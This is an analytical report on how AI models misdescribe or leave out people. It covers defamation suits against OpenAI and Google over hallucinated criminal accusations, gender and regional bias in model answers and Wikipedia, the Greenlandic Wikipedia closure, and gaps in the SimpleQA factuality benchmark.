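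A score of zero in Monperrus's test can mean either an accurate biography or a cautious one. GPT-5 nano made no errors, but it also gave the shortest answer, about an eighth as long as gpt-oss-20b's. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognized figure by his name. Monperrus agrees that he isn't famous, but notes that the answer also gave no information about him. Each model answered only once, so small differences in the ranking could be due to chance. For example, GPT-5.1 made two errors, while the earlier GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.2 made none.

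Blocking a name stops false statements even about someone the model recognizes. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message instead of producing certain names, including those of David Mayer, the Australian mayor Brian Hood and the American law professor Jonathan Turley. Christakis's *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* cites press reports that ChatGPT had falsely linked a mayor to a scandal and falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. OpenAI removed the block on David Mayer's name, which it said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

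This kind of filter matches a name, so it affects everyone who has that name. Another Brian Hood could not have used ChatGPT to write a CV with his name on it, and his employer could not have used it to summarize a document he had signed. Filtering a common name does the most harm, because thousands of people may have it. The filter also removes true statements about the person it protects, such as a professor's publications. It normally helps only people who have discovered a false answer and persuaded the company to act, which most private people never will.

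**Live search** does more to preserve accurate information, and it ended the murder story about Holmen. But it can still return false information about private people. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT displayed photos of different people when reporters asked about Holmen again. DLN News reported that further searches for his name produced new false statements, although none about killing his children.

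Copilot confused Bernklau, a reporter, with the people he wrote about, even though it could search the web and the articles about the trials were presumably accurate. A model that uses search can also attribute a convicted criminal's record to someone with the same name.

A narrower rule would let a model accuse someone of a crime only if a page it has found contains that accusation against the same person. This would have protected Holmen without preventing ChatGPT from discussing him. It could have protected Bernklau too, but only if Copilot had checked whether he was the author or the defendant. If several people shared the name, the model would also need to match a second detail, such as an age or a workplace, and leave out the accusation if it could not.

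## Defamation suits against OpenAI and Google

Holmen complained to a regulator under data-protection law. In the United States, someone falsely called a criminal by a chatbot would more likely sue for defamation. OpenAI won one such case in 2025. In 2026, judges allowed two suits against Google to go ahead, and a German court ordered Google to stop showing false claims about two publishers. No court has yet awarded damages in any of the cases described here.

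### What a claimant has to prove

American defamation law varies by state, but *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), an overview by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists four things claimants generally have to prove: a false statement of fact about them, publication to someone else, fault on the publisher's part, and harm to their reputation. AI companies rarely dispute that the statement was false. If the law treats the company as the speaker, an answer to a single user other than the claimant may count as publication.

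A private figure suing for defamation generally has to show only negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Someone prominent in one public debate can count as a "limited-purpose" public figure, who has to meet the higher standard for statements connected with that debate.

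Actual malice is hard to prove even against a newspaper. The evidence must be "clear and convincing" and must concern the particular people responsible for the publication. Nobody at a chatbot company normally sees an answer before the user does, so it is hard to argue that anyone there knew it was false. Claimants therefore rely heavily on earlier complaints that should have alerted the company.

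Courts sometimes presume harm, for example when a statement accuses someone of a crime. But if the statement involves a matter of public concern, even a private figure may need to prove actual malice to benefit from that presumption. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects that most claimants against AI companies will have to prove their actual losses.

### The judgment for OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio programmes and campaigns for gun rights. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarized the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in, but when he supplied only a link, it replied that it couldn't open the link. After he kept asking, it described a lawsuit that accused Walters of embezzling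 from the foundation. Riehl, who was on the foundation's board, worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia's Superior Court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out her three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

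The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Messages in the chat had warned him that ChatGPT couldn't read the document and that its training data ended at a certain date. OpenAI also warned about errors in its terms of use, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT produced made-up information.

Second, Walters had not shown fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent facts. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it was, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. He also didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Cason added that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure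 on gun rights, so he needed to prove actual malice, which is harder to prove than negligence.

The third ground was that Walters had not been harmed. He admitted in his deposition that the answer had not damaged him, which defeated any presumption that it had. He couldn't recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that the claim was so weak that the ruling offers little guidance on stronger ones. A private person who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot could overcome the first and third grounds, but the second would still be a serious obstacle. Goldman points out that OpenAI is so dominant that it largely sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard. A claimant would need an expert who could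 identify a specific precaution the company should have taken.

### Three suits against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says that, unlike Walters, it had readers who believed a false statement and acted on it. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The government had never sued it. The company blames an AI Overview, an AI-written summary that Google displays above its search results, and alleges that the summary's cited sources didn't support the claim.

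Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. Quinn Emanuel puts the documented cancellations at hundreds of thousands of dollars and the damages claimed at $110–210 million, more than a hundred times the documented amount. The company may therefore have a strong case that it suffered some harm but a much weaker one for the full sum. Most of the reported litigation so far has been about which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, but Mealey's reported in *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) that a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline.

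Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI products allegedly produced between August and October 2025. They include claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, and that he had shot a man in the leg. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Judge Meghan Adams of Delaware's Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026. She did not decide whether Google defamed Starbuck, because a judge ruling on such a motion assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. Delaware courts then ask only whether the claimant could possibly win, an easier test to meet than the "plausibility" that federal courts require.

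Starbuck's best evidence of actual malice is probably his warnings to Google. He began complaining publicly in December 2023 about Bard, an earlier chatbot, and a Google employee corresponded with him about it. He also sent the company two written notices in July and August 2025, shortly before the first of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the notices, but she reasoned that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who could correct them.

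He also relies on the AI's output about itself. By his account, that output described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him and said that 2,843,917 users had been given false statements about him. Adams would not rule out either claim before the two sides exchanged evidence. However, chatbots don't normally have access to other users' conversations or to their developers' motives, so the bias claim and the suspiciously exact number could be inventions, like the criminal record.

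Starbuck had previously sued Meta over a chatbot's claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. That case settled in August 2025. Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI, according to Quinn Emanuel.

The third claimant, James Keene, became an FBI informant while in prison for a drug offence and helped gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. Apple TV based its series *Black Bird* on his memoir. In May and June 2025, AI Overviews described Keene as serving a life sentence, in one case for murdering three women. They cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain those claims. The overviews probably attributed facts about Hall to Keene, much as Copilot seems to have attributed defendants' crimes to the court reporter Martin Bernklau.

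On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, allowed the case to proceed over three of the four overviews, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). The fourth had described Keene as a convicted drug trafficker. (He pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs, though the conviction was later expunged.)

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that Google apologized, but that false overviews continued to appear until late September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he counts as a limited public figure and so must prove actual malice. The complaint's first page mentions damages of at least $2.5 million, but a later passage asks for "$250.000.000", which appears to mean $250 million.

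### The German injunction

A regional court in Munich ruled against Google on 28 May 2026 in a case brought by a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). In January, a search for the name of the publishers' online shop and the German word for "scam" had produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dishonest practices, including trapping customers in subscriptions. The publishers argued that the overview had mixed in information about unrelated companies.

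The court issued an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the claims while the dispute continues. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the overview as Google's own content, so Google could not rely on EU rules that limit the liability of search engines and hosting services for other people's material.

Google said it would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). Connor noted in Deutsche Welle that the ruling was not yet final.

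The publishers had an easier task than Walters because they asked for an order to stop the statements, not for damages, and German law generally doesn't require proof of fault for such an order. An order like this could suit a private person who mainly wants a false accusation to disappear, but they would still have to know about the accusation.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields American websites from liability for content that someone else provides. Quinn Emanuel considers it unsettled whether this covers AI-written answers. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You* that it does not. Google did not invoke Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's case.

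### Warnings, misled readers and corrections

OpenAI and Google both argue that they warn users about errors. AEI, an American think tank, considers the Georgia ruling useful because it gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults. Walters' lawyers had argued that warnings should not excuse a company that continues to spread falsehoods. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes them calling OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits a story may be untrue and then tells it anyway. If a general warning always protected the company, nobody could win a suit over a chatbot's answer, however damaging.

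The 2026 American rulings leave open the legal effect of warnings about errors. Google told Durkin that every AI Overview carries a notice that it "may include mistakes", but Keene's lawyers said they saw no such notice in test searches. Durkin and Adams both declined to consider the warnings at this stage because the complaints didn't mention them. What the users saw will therefore matter later in both cases.

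Durkin also thought the setting made a difference. Riehl had deliberately asked a chatbot to do a task, and it had given him several signs that the result was unreliable, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is looking for a fact. Google argued that such a person could follow the link and discover the error. Durkin replied that many people would have no reason to, because a citation makes a statement look as if somebody has already checked it. The Munich court also rejected the argument that users could check for themselves.

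Advice to check a model's output is also less useful when the subject is obscure. Riehl had a copy of the real lawsuit, and anyone who opened Keene's Wikipedia article could have seen that it didn't support the overview. For a private person, there may be no other page to check. Courts that ask what a reasonable reader would have believed should therefore be more receptive to a private person's claim than to Walters'.

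A second defence is that nobody believed the statement. OpenAI argued in Walters' case that there was "no listener who believed the alleged defamatory content", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules*. This argument helped OpenAI in Georgia but may not work elsewhere. Adams noted that a claimant in Delaware has to show only that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, not that any particular reader believed it.

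Companies also point to how quickly they correct errors, and Google told Reuters that it acts swiftly when an overview breaks its policies. The Munich court's account of the facts describes a slower process. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and Google replied the same day that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address. The lawyers resubmitted the complaint through an online form. The publishers say that a similar overview appeared on 10 February. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later overviews explicitly warned readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts, so the problem could be fixed, but the publishers had lawyers pressing for a correction.

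Keene's amended complaint alleges that a Google overview in June 2025 described him as serving life without parole in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. He says that he complained and Google apologized, but that the same claim appeared in another overview almost a year later.

Repeated errors matter legally because courts usually judge fault at the time of publication. A company may have had no way to know about the first false answer, but it would find that harder to argue about the tenth if the subject had complained about the previous nine. The complaint also has to reach someone able to act on it. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no binding authority requiring Starbuck to do so when filing the case.

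### Who gets to court

These are the claimants in the four American cases:

| Claimant | Position | Who else saw the statements | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters | Public figure | A journalist who worked out that they were false | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric | Business with cancelled contracts | Former customers, by its account | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
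| Robby Starbuck | Public figure | Two unnamed people, his children and colleagues, by his account | Dismissal denied, July 2026 |
| James Keene | Limited public figure | Family, friends and acquaintances, by his account | Amended complaint, October 2026 |

None of these plaintiffs is an unknown private person. PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over two years, which is far too few to show what kinds of people models misdescribe most often. The people who sue are also not a random sample of those with grounds to, because a claimant has to discover the false statement, show that someone else saw it, and pay for a lawsuit, all of which are easier for a public figure or a business.

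Suppose that models falsely accuse 1,000 private people and 100 public figures of crimes. If 5% of the private people find out, 10% of those can identify someone else who read the accusation, and 5% of those can afford to sue, one in 4,000 will sue, so this group will probably file no suits. If the corresponding rates for public figures are 80%, 50% and 30%, 12 of them will sue. Every claimant would then probably be a public figure, although 10 of every 11 people accused were private.

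The shortage of private claimants is not evidence that models defame private people more often, either. There would also be few claimants if models seldom defamed private people, and Xu and colleagues found that the Apertus models refused most requests for biographies of them. Court records can show that a certain kind of error happens, and sometimes how much damage it did, but not how often it happens.

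Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 after its Bing search engine merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The summary introduced "The Aerospace Professor" and then, after the word "However", said he had been sentenced to 18 years in prison for seditious conspiracy. In October 2024, the court sent the dispute to arbitration, which is usually private, and the case never reached a public ruling. A ruling might have set an important precedent for people with little written about them, who are at particular risk of being confused with namesakes.

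Defamation law is more favorable to private people, who generally have to prove only negligence and may not need to show financial losses. Google argued that Starbuck had to show damage under the law of Tennessee, where he lives, and Adams held that his allegations of emotional distress were enough at this stage. A private person terrified by a false murder accusation could make a similar argument.

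But these advantages help only someone who knows about the statement and can prove that another person received it. Holmen, for example, could lose an American defamation suit because he doesn't allege that anyone else saw the story about him. Wolf River learned of its problem because customers explained why they had cancelled. An employer who rejects an applicant after consulting a chatbot may give no reason, and the applicant will never know what to complain about. Without a complaint, the AI company receives no warning that could later help to prove fault.

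Even Starbuck, who has a large following, may have trouble here. His lawyer conceded that the two people who approached him about the statements would probably have to be named and questioned under oath, and that this could be a problem. A private person might have no such witnesses.

The company's records might show who asked about a claimant and what the AI answered. But claimants can normally demand those records only after their case survives a motion to dismiss, and to survive it they must allege that someone else saw the statement. Delaware courts have accepted allegations as general as publication to "members of the community". A federal court could require more detail, which a claimant who saw the accusation only on their own screen might not have.

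## How minority subjects are left out or overwritten

The people suing OpenAI and Google all object to something an AI product wrote about them. Someone a chatbot leaves out has no such claim, and may never find out. If a nurse founded a town's first clinic and someone asks a chatbot who did, it might say it doesn't know, or it might name a well-known doctor who worked there. Someone might also publish a chatbot-written article that credits the doctor, and later readers and models might rely on it.

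Minority subjects can be erased in three ways: the model gives no answer, it names someone better known instead, or false text displaces the true record. Abstention rates measure the first. Replacement is harder to count because the better-known answer is sometimes also correct. Researchers can miss displacement entirely if they use the false text as their ground truth.

### Olympic results when the question leaves out gender

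Many Olympic events have a men's and a women's competition, so a question about who won the medals in the coxed eights in 2012 has two correct answers. Biester (2025), in *Sports and Women's Sports*, used such questions to test whether models treat the men's event as the default. The data covered 169 pairs of team events held between 1988 and 2021. Biester asked six models about each event with and without the gender stated, and human annotators marked which countries the answers named as medallists.

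Biester calculated three scores. Each runs from −1 to +1, and a positive score favours men.

- **Knowledge** uses the questions that state the gender. It is the average F1 for men's events minus the average F1 for women's events.
- **Explicit bias** uses the questions without a gender, when the answer labels its results as men's or women's. An answer scores +1 if it gives only men's medallists, 0 if it gives both and −1 if it gives only women's.
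- **Implicit bias** covers answers to those questions that list medallists without any label. It is the average F1 when the answers are compared with the men's results, minus the average F1 when they are compared with the women's.

| | Average F1 | Knowledge | Explicit bias | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
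| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

None of the knowledge scores was statistically significant, and four of the six models did slightly better on women's events. The models could therefore recall the women's results about as well as the men's, but were more likely to leave out the women's results when the question didn't ask for them. This distinguishes erasure from ignorance more clearly than Rhue and colleagues' study of start-up founders, where GPT-4 often named men as the founders of companies founded by women but may not have known who the real founders were.

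Explicit bias was significant for every model except the two Llamas. The scores show a tendency towards men, though not in every answer. GPT-4o's score of 0.13 means that, among answers that stated a gender, men-only answers outnumbered women-only answers by 13 percentage points. The score doesn't show how many answers gave both results.

Most models also had significant implicit bias, which Biester considers potentially more harmful because the user can't tell that anything is missing. An unlabelled men's result is a wrong answer for someone who wanted the women's. The implicit scores may understate how often this happens, because the same countries often win medals in both events. If the two events share two of their three medal-winning countries, an answer that copies the men's result scores 1 against the men's results and 0.67 against the women's, a difference of only 0.33. GPT-4o's implicit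 score is also based on few answers, because it left the gender out of only 14% of them, or about 24 of 169. Llama 3.1 70B left it out of 53%, so its score of 0.29 is based on more of them.

The bias favoured men in some sports and women in others. Averaged over all six models, fencing scored 0.43, swimming 0.36 and rowing 0.28, while artistic gymnastics scored −0.32, in favour of women. Biester points out that American television has long given women's gymnastics a large share of its coverage, and that stars such as Simone Biles may influence the models. That would fit the idea that the bias depends on how much people write about each event, but Biester didn't measure the amount of text. Basketball scored only 0.05, even though its men's leagues are much more famous.

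A standard factuality test would miss most of this. Its questions normally have a single correct answer, so their writers specify "men's" or "women's" where necessary, as Wei and colleagues did in a question about the men's World Cup. If a tester left out the gender, a correctly labelled list of the men's medallists would still have 100% precision.

### Women's biographies on Wikipedia

Women are also underrepresented in the text that models learn from. About 19% of English Wikipedia biographies are about women, according to *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024). The share was 15% in 2015, when volunteers founded Women in Red, a project that writes missing biographies of women. Nobody knows what the share would be if Wikipedia covered everyone who met its standards, so the 19% doesn't directly measure how many women are left out.

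Wikipedia editors' decisions provide better evidence. When the physicist Donna Strickland won a Nobel Prize in 2018, she had no Wikipedia article, although the two men who shared the prize had had articles since 2005. Someone had drafted one for her, but editors hadn't considered her notable enough. Huq and Ciampaglia studied deletion debates from 2001 to 2023 and found that editors nominated women's biographies for deletion sooner than men's. Editors can also resolve a debate by merging a biography into another article or redirecting readers there, and they did this from women's biographies to men's more often than the reverse. A reader who looks up the woman then arrives at an article about a man, and a chatbot user who asks about her might similarly get an answer about him.

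The same filtering can distort tests of models. Huq and Ciampaglia cite earlier research finding that women with Wikipedia articles were on average better known than men with articles, as measured by language editions and Google results. A benchmark that draws its subjects from Wikipedia would therefore compare relatively famous women with less famous men. If models make more errors about obscure people, the benchmark would understate their errors about women, because many obscure women would be missing from it.

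### The closure of the Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers, but its Wikipedia never attracted enough of them to maintain it. On 12 September 2025, the language committee of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, accepted a proposal to close the site. According to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. People had filled the site with text from experimental translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate, and much of it was nonsense. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete it.

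The committee decided that the site risked harming the language. It allowed any remaining content to move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial versions of new editions.

The lack of contributors has causes outside Wikipedia. Eurac Research's *Greenland* cites the Greenlandic edition as an example of how marginalization extends online. It reports that Greenlanders often go to Denmark for higher education, where Danish and English dominate. Public authorities in Greenland also often write legal documents in Danish. As a result, people write less in Greenlandic, which leaves less text for an encyclopedia or a model to use.

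Bad machine translation could make later models worse through a feedback loop:

1. A translation program trained on little Greenlandic produces nonsense.
2. Someone who can't read Greenlandic posts it on Wikipedia.
3. An AI developer looking for Greenlandic text collects the page, because few other sources exist.
4. The developer's next model learns the nonsense as if it were Greenlandic.
5. People use that model to write more pages.

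The loop would be most damaging in small languages because they have so little good text to outweigh the bad. If a developer has 10 million words of good text in a language, adding 2 million words of bad translation makes a sixth of the total bad. The same 2 million words would make up 0.0002% of the total if added to a trillion words of English.

Only part of this loop is well supported. The committee's account documents the first two steps for Greenlandic. The third is plausible because developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, as Huq and Ciampaglia note, although a careful developer might filter out an edition known to be bad. The fourth and fifth steps are supported only by argument, as the committee was worried about misrepresenting the language and didn't test any models. Researchers could measure the effect by training two copies of a model, one with the machine-translated pages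 and one without, much as Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model without certain documents.

Even if the loop works as described, it would mainly affect people who use Greenlandic, not Greenlanders who are the subject of questions in Danish or English.

404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes another source of machine-made errors, an organization called OKA that pays translators and uses language models to automate most of their work. One draft, about the French La Bourdonnaye family, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origin. The Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu checked the page and found that it "doesn't talk about the La Bourdonnaye family at all". This error is harder to spot than garbled Greenlandic because the article looks properly sourced. Catching it took an editor with access to the book and time to check it, and the Greenlandic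 edition had only one administrator.

Closing the Greenlandic edition removes false text, but it also leaves Greenlandic speakers without a Wikipedia in their language. In the terms used above, it replaces displacement with no answer. Closure was probably the less harmful option because the edition had so few contributors and so much unintelligible text.

### Indigenous subjects

Much of the writing about AI and Indigenous peoples warns of misrepresentation without measuring it. In *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems strip Indigenous knowledge of its context, and that online material about it is often limited and written by outsiders. They also argue that AI-generated text can in turn influence how people pass on that knowledge. If outsiders wrote most of the available text, a model could reproduce it faithfully and still misrepresent the community, and scoring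 the model against the same text would not reveal the problem.

The researchers worked with Inuit partners to list nine areas of knowledge, such as food, land and governance, and used language software to find references to them in 417 documents about the Canadian Arctic. An expert reviewed a fifth of the names and terms that one tool had picked out and accepted 95% of them. This shows that the tool can label relevant passages fairly accurately, but the study didn't measure how often a chatbot makes false statements about Inuit.

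Gaps in official records are better documented. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (Gupta, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the Urban Indian Health Institute of 5,712 cases of missing or murdered Indigenous people in the United States, of which only 116, or 2%, appeared in federal databases. Families and advocates have recorded other information in social media groups, local news and flyers. A chatbot that relied on the federal databases would find nothing about nearly all of these people. This is an inference about what a model could find, not a measured error rate, and a model with access to the families' pages might do much better.

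Some absences are deliberate. Azin and colleagues describe Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station that refused to sell its recordings to companies and wrote its own licence to control their use. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project demanded the deletion of data improperly extracted and placed in AI repositories. Baker (2026) reports in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* that developers of Inuktitut language technology want it to remain community-owned, to guard against malicious uses of AI.

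These communities may prefer that a commercial model give no answer, but withholding their own material doesn't guarantee that, because the model can still draw on what outsiders have written about them.

### Subjects missing from Wikipedia and Wikidata

Models may also preserve information about people and places that reference works leave out. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from what it had learned in training. They started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and repeatedly had the model write about the subjects linked in its earlier articles. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, they found no Wikipedia page for the subjects of 433. Some of these subjects may be on Wikipedia under another title, because the search used only the name the model had given.

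The researchers looked for evidence about these 433 subjects on 133 selected websites, including those of governments, academic publishers and news agencies. They found usable pages for 311. A smaller language model, GPT-4.1-nano, then judged whether the evidence supported each claim, contradicted it or didn't settle it:

| | Supported | Contradicted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 567 subjects with a Wikipedia page | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
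| 311 subjects without one | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

Saeed and Razniewski report a precision of 98.3% for the subjects without a Wikipedia page, but their formula leaves out unsettled claims. Including those claims, as FActScore's definition does, lowers precision to 57.6%. Both figures exclude the 122 subjects with no usable evidence. If the articles about those subjects contained as many claims as the others, the evidence supported only about 41% of all claims about the 433 subjects.

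The share of the model's claims that were supported fell from 94% one link away from Vannevar Bush to 56% six links away. The share contradicted stayed at 2% or below, while the share neither supported nor contradicted rose from 4% to 43%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that it was not making more false statements, and that the evidence didn't cover the facts the model stated.

That conclusion is too strong. Missing documentation would produce this pattern, but so would invention, because few websites contradict a made-up detail about a little-known person. If an article says that the founder of a clinic trained in Leeds when she actually trained in York, and no website mentions her training, the claim counts as unsettled. Even if every verdict was correct, the share of false claims for the 311 subjects could be anywhere from about 1% to 42%.

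*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the subjects themselves are usually real. The researchers extracted 38 million short factual statements about 1.6 million entities from GPT-5.1 to build a database called GPTKB 2.0. In a random sample of 1,000 entities, 368 were missing from Wikidata. Web checks confirmed that 90.5% of these existed, and another 4.9% seemed plausible. The researchers found no supporting evidence for the remaining 4.6%, compared with 2% of a sample from the whole database.

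Confirming that something exists is much easier than confirming a model's claims about it. A model can also sometimes guess that something exists. GPTKB 2.0 contains 309 separate entries called "Faculty of Law", and a model could often guess correctly that a given university has one. Such an entry may be missing from Wikidata, but it adds little new knowledge. A little-known novelist would be a better example of new knowledge, because a model can't infer from a general pattern that a particular novelist exists.

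In both projects, the model also chose the subjects, which it can't do when a user asks about a particular person. When asked about 100 entities that Giordano and Razniewski had made up, GPT-5.4 described 22 of them. The most reasonable reading is that most subjects these models raise unprompted are real, but an unknown share of the unsettled details are invented. Researchers could estimate that share more closely by checking a sample of those details in archives or with the people concerned, as Monperrus did with biographies of himself.

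It is also unclear whether the additional entries are mainly about neglected groups. GPTKB 2.0 as a whole has about 70,000 male and 34,000 female entries, so about a third of the entries with a recorded gender are female. That share is higher than English Wikipedia's, though the two collections may not count the same kinds of subject. The imbalance by country is severe, with 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China.

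The LLMpedia software can also leave people out. If its articles link to two people by exactly the same name, it treats the second as a repeat of the first, and only one gets an article. GPTKB 2.0 avoids most such mergers by storing a description with each name. In 100 cases where it matched a name to an existing entry with the same name, 98 of the matches were correct.

Another of Saeed and Razniewski's experiments shows that a model can leave people out without becoming less accurate. They had models write about the US civil rights movement from different political viewpoints. Left-leaning articles gave more prominence to grassroots organizers, while conservative ones focused on established institutions. Across all topics, precision differed by at most 3.6 points between viewpoints. A grassroots organizer could therefore be left out of one version with little change in the precision score.

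Publishing such articles could also create misleading evidence for invented claims. If another website copied the claim that the nurse trained in Leeds, a later fact-checker could find that page and mark the claim as supported. Saeed and Razniewski released their verdicts with the articles, but a copy might not include them.

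## Who is missing from factuality tests

Developers use factuality tests to check whether a new model makes fewer errors than the last one. If a test has few questions about a group of people, a model can get much worse at describing them while its score barely changes. The best-known tests have few questions about most of the world, and their rules for choosing questions leave out nearly everyone who lacks a public record.

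### The questions in SimpleQA

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, quickly became an industry standard after its release in late 2024. Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, went through every question and counted references to the Global South, which roughly means the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America:

| | Questions | Share of the test |
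|---|---|---|
| All Global South | 362 | 8.4% |
| Colombia | 128 | 3.0% |
| Founding dates of Colombian municipalities | 117 | 2.7% |
| Global South without Colombia | 234 | 5.4% |

Colombia looks well covered, but all except 11 of its questions ask when a municipality was founded. Near-identical questions also add little information, because a model that has learned a list of founding dates will get most of them right and other models will get most of them wrong. Statisticians estimate how many independent questions such a group is worth with

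effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here, n is the number of questions and r is the correlation between the results. If r is 0.5, the 117 questions give about as much information as two independent questions.

Zahra and colleagues attribute the 117 questions to a single contributor, which is plausible but is an inference. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) count 119 such questions in *SimpleQA Verified* and also suspect one contributor, but they note that OpenAI didn't release contributor IDs.

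The sources are almost as concentrated as the questions. Wei and colleagues, who created SimpleQA, report that Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Zahra and colleagues found that 39.6% of the source links lead to English Wikipedia and only 1.0% to Wikipedia in any other language. Nearly half of that 1.0% lead to Spanish articles about Colombian municipalities. Zahra and colleagues classify the remaining 59.4% as English-language sources, but they don't describe checking what language those pages are in.

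### Weak points of the audit

The counts are the strongest part of the audit because anyone can repeat them on the public data. They may be slightly low, since a question can name a person without naming their country.

The cultural scores are much weaker. Zahra and colleagues used a program to rate every question from 0 to 2 on six possible problems. Two people then rated 52 of the questions independently and discussed their disagreements. The last column gives their agreement after that discussion, where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce and a negative number is worse than chance:

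| Possible problem | Average score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a single indisputable answer | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Excludes oral or community knowledge | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Needs English-language sources | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Has a Western reference point | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Credits individuals, not groups | 0.07 | −0.24 |
| Leaves out the Global South or gives a colonial view of it | 0.08 | −0.40 |

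The program gave every question a 1 for needing English-language sources. That point makes up more than half of the average total of 1.78, but it doesn't distinguish one question from another. The human raters' scores varied between questions, because an agreement of 0.57 would be impossible otherwise.

The scoring of the last problem in the table has a more serious flaw. The instructions give 2 points to a question that leaves out the Global South, as most SimpleQA questions do, yet the program gave 92% of questions a 0 and none a 2. It seems to have scored questions for colonial framing instead, which is likely to appear mainly in questions about former colonies. This may partly explain why questions about the Global South received worse scores than the rest. The audit also describes the Colombian founding dates as Spanish colonial records, but SimpleQA dates the founding of Turbo to 1840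 and Tipacoque to 1968, after Colombia became independent.

The audit also contains smaller errors. It calls the 52 questions a 10% sample, but they are 1.2% of the test. Its three regional groups are supposed to exclude Colombia, yet they add up to 4,326, the number of questions in the whole test. Two of the groups also have average totals below 1, the lowest total a question can have.

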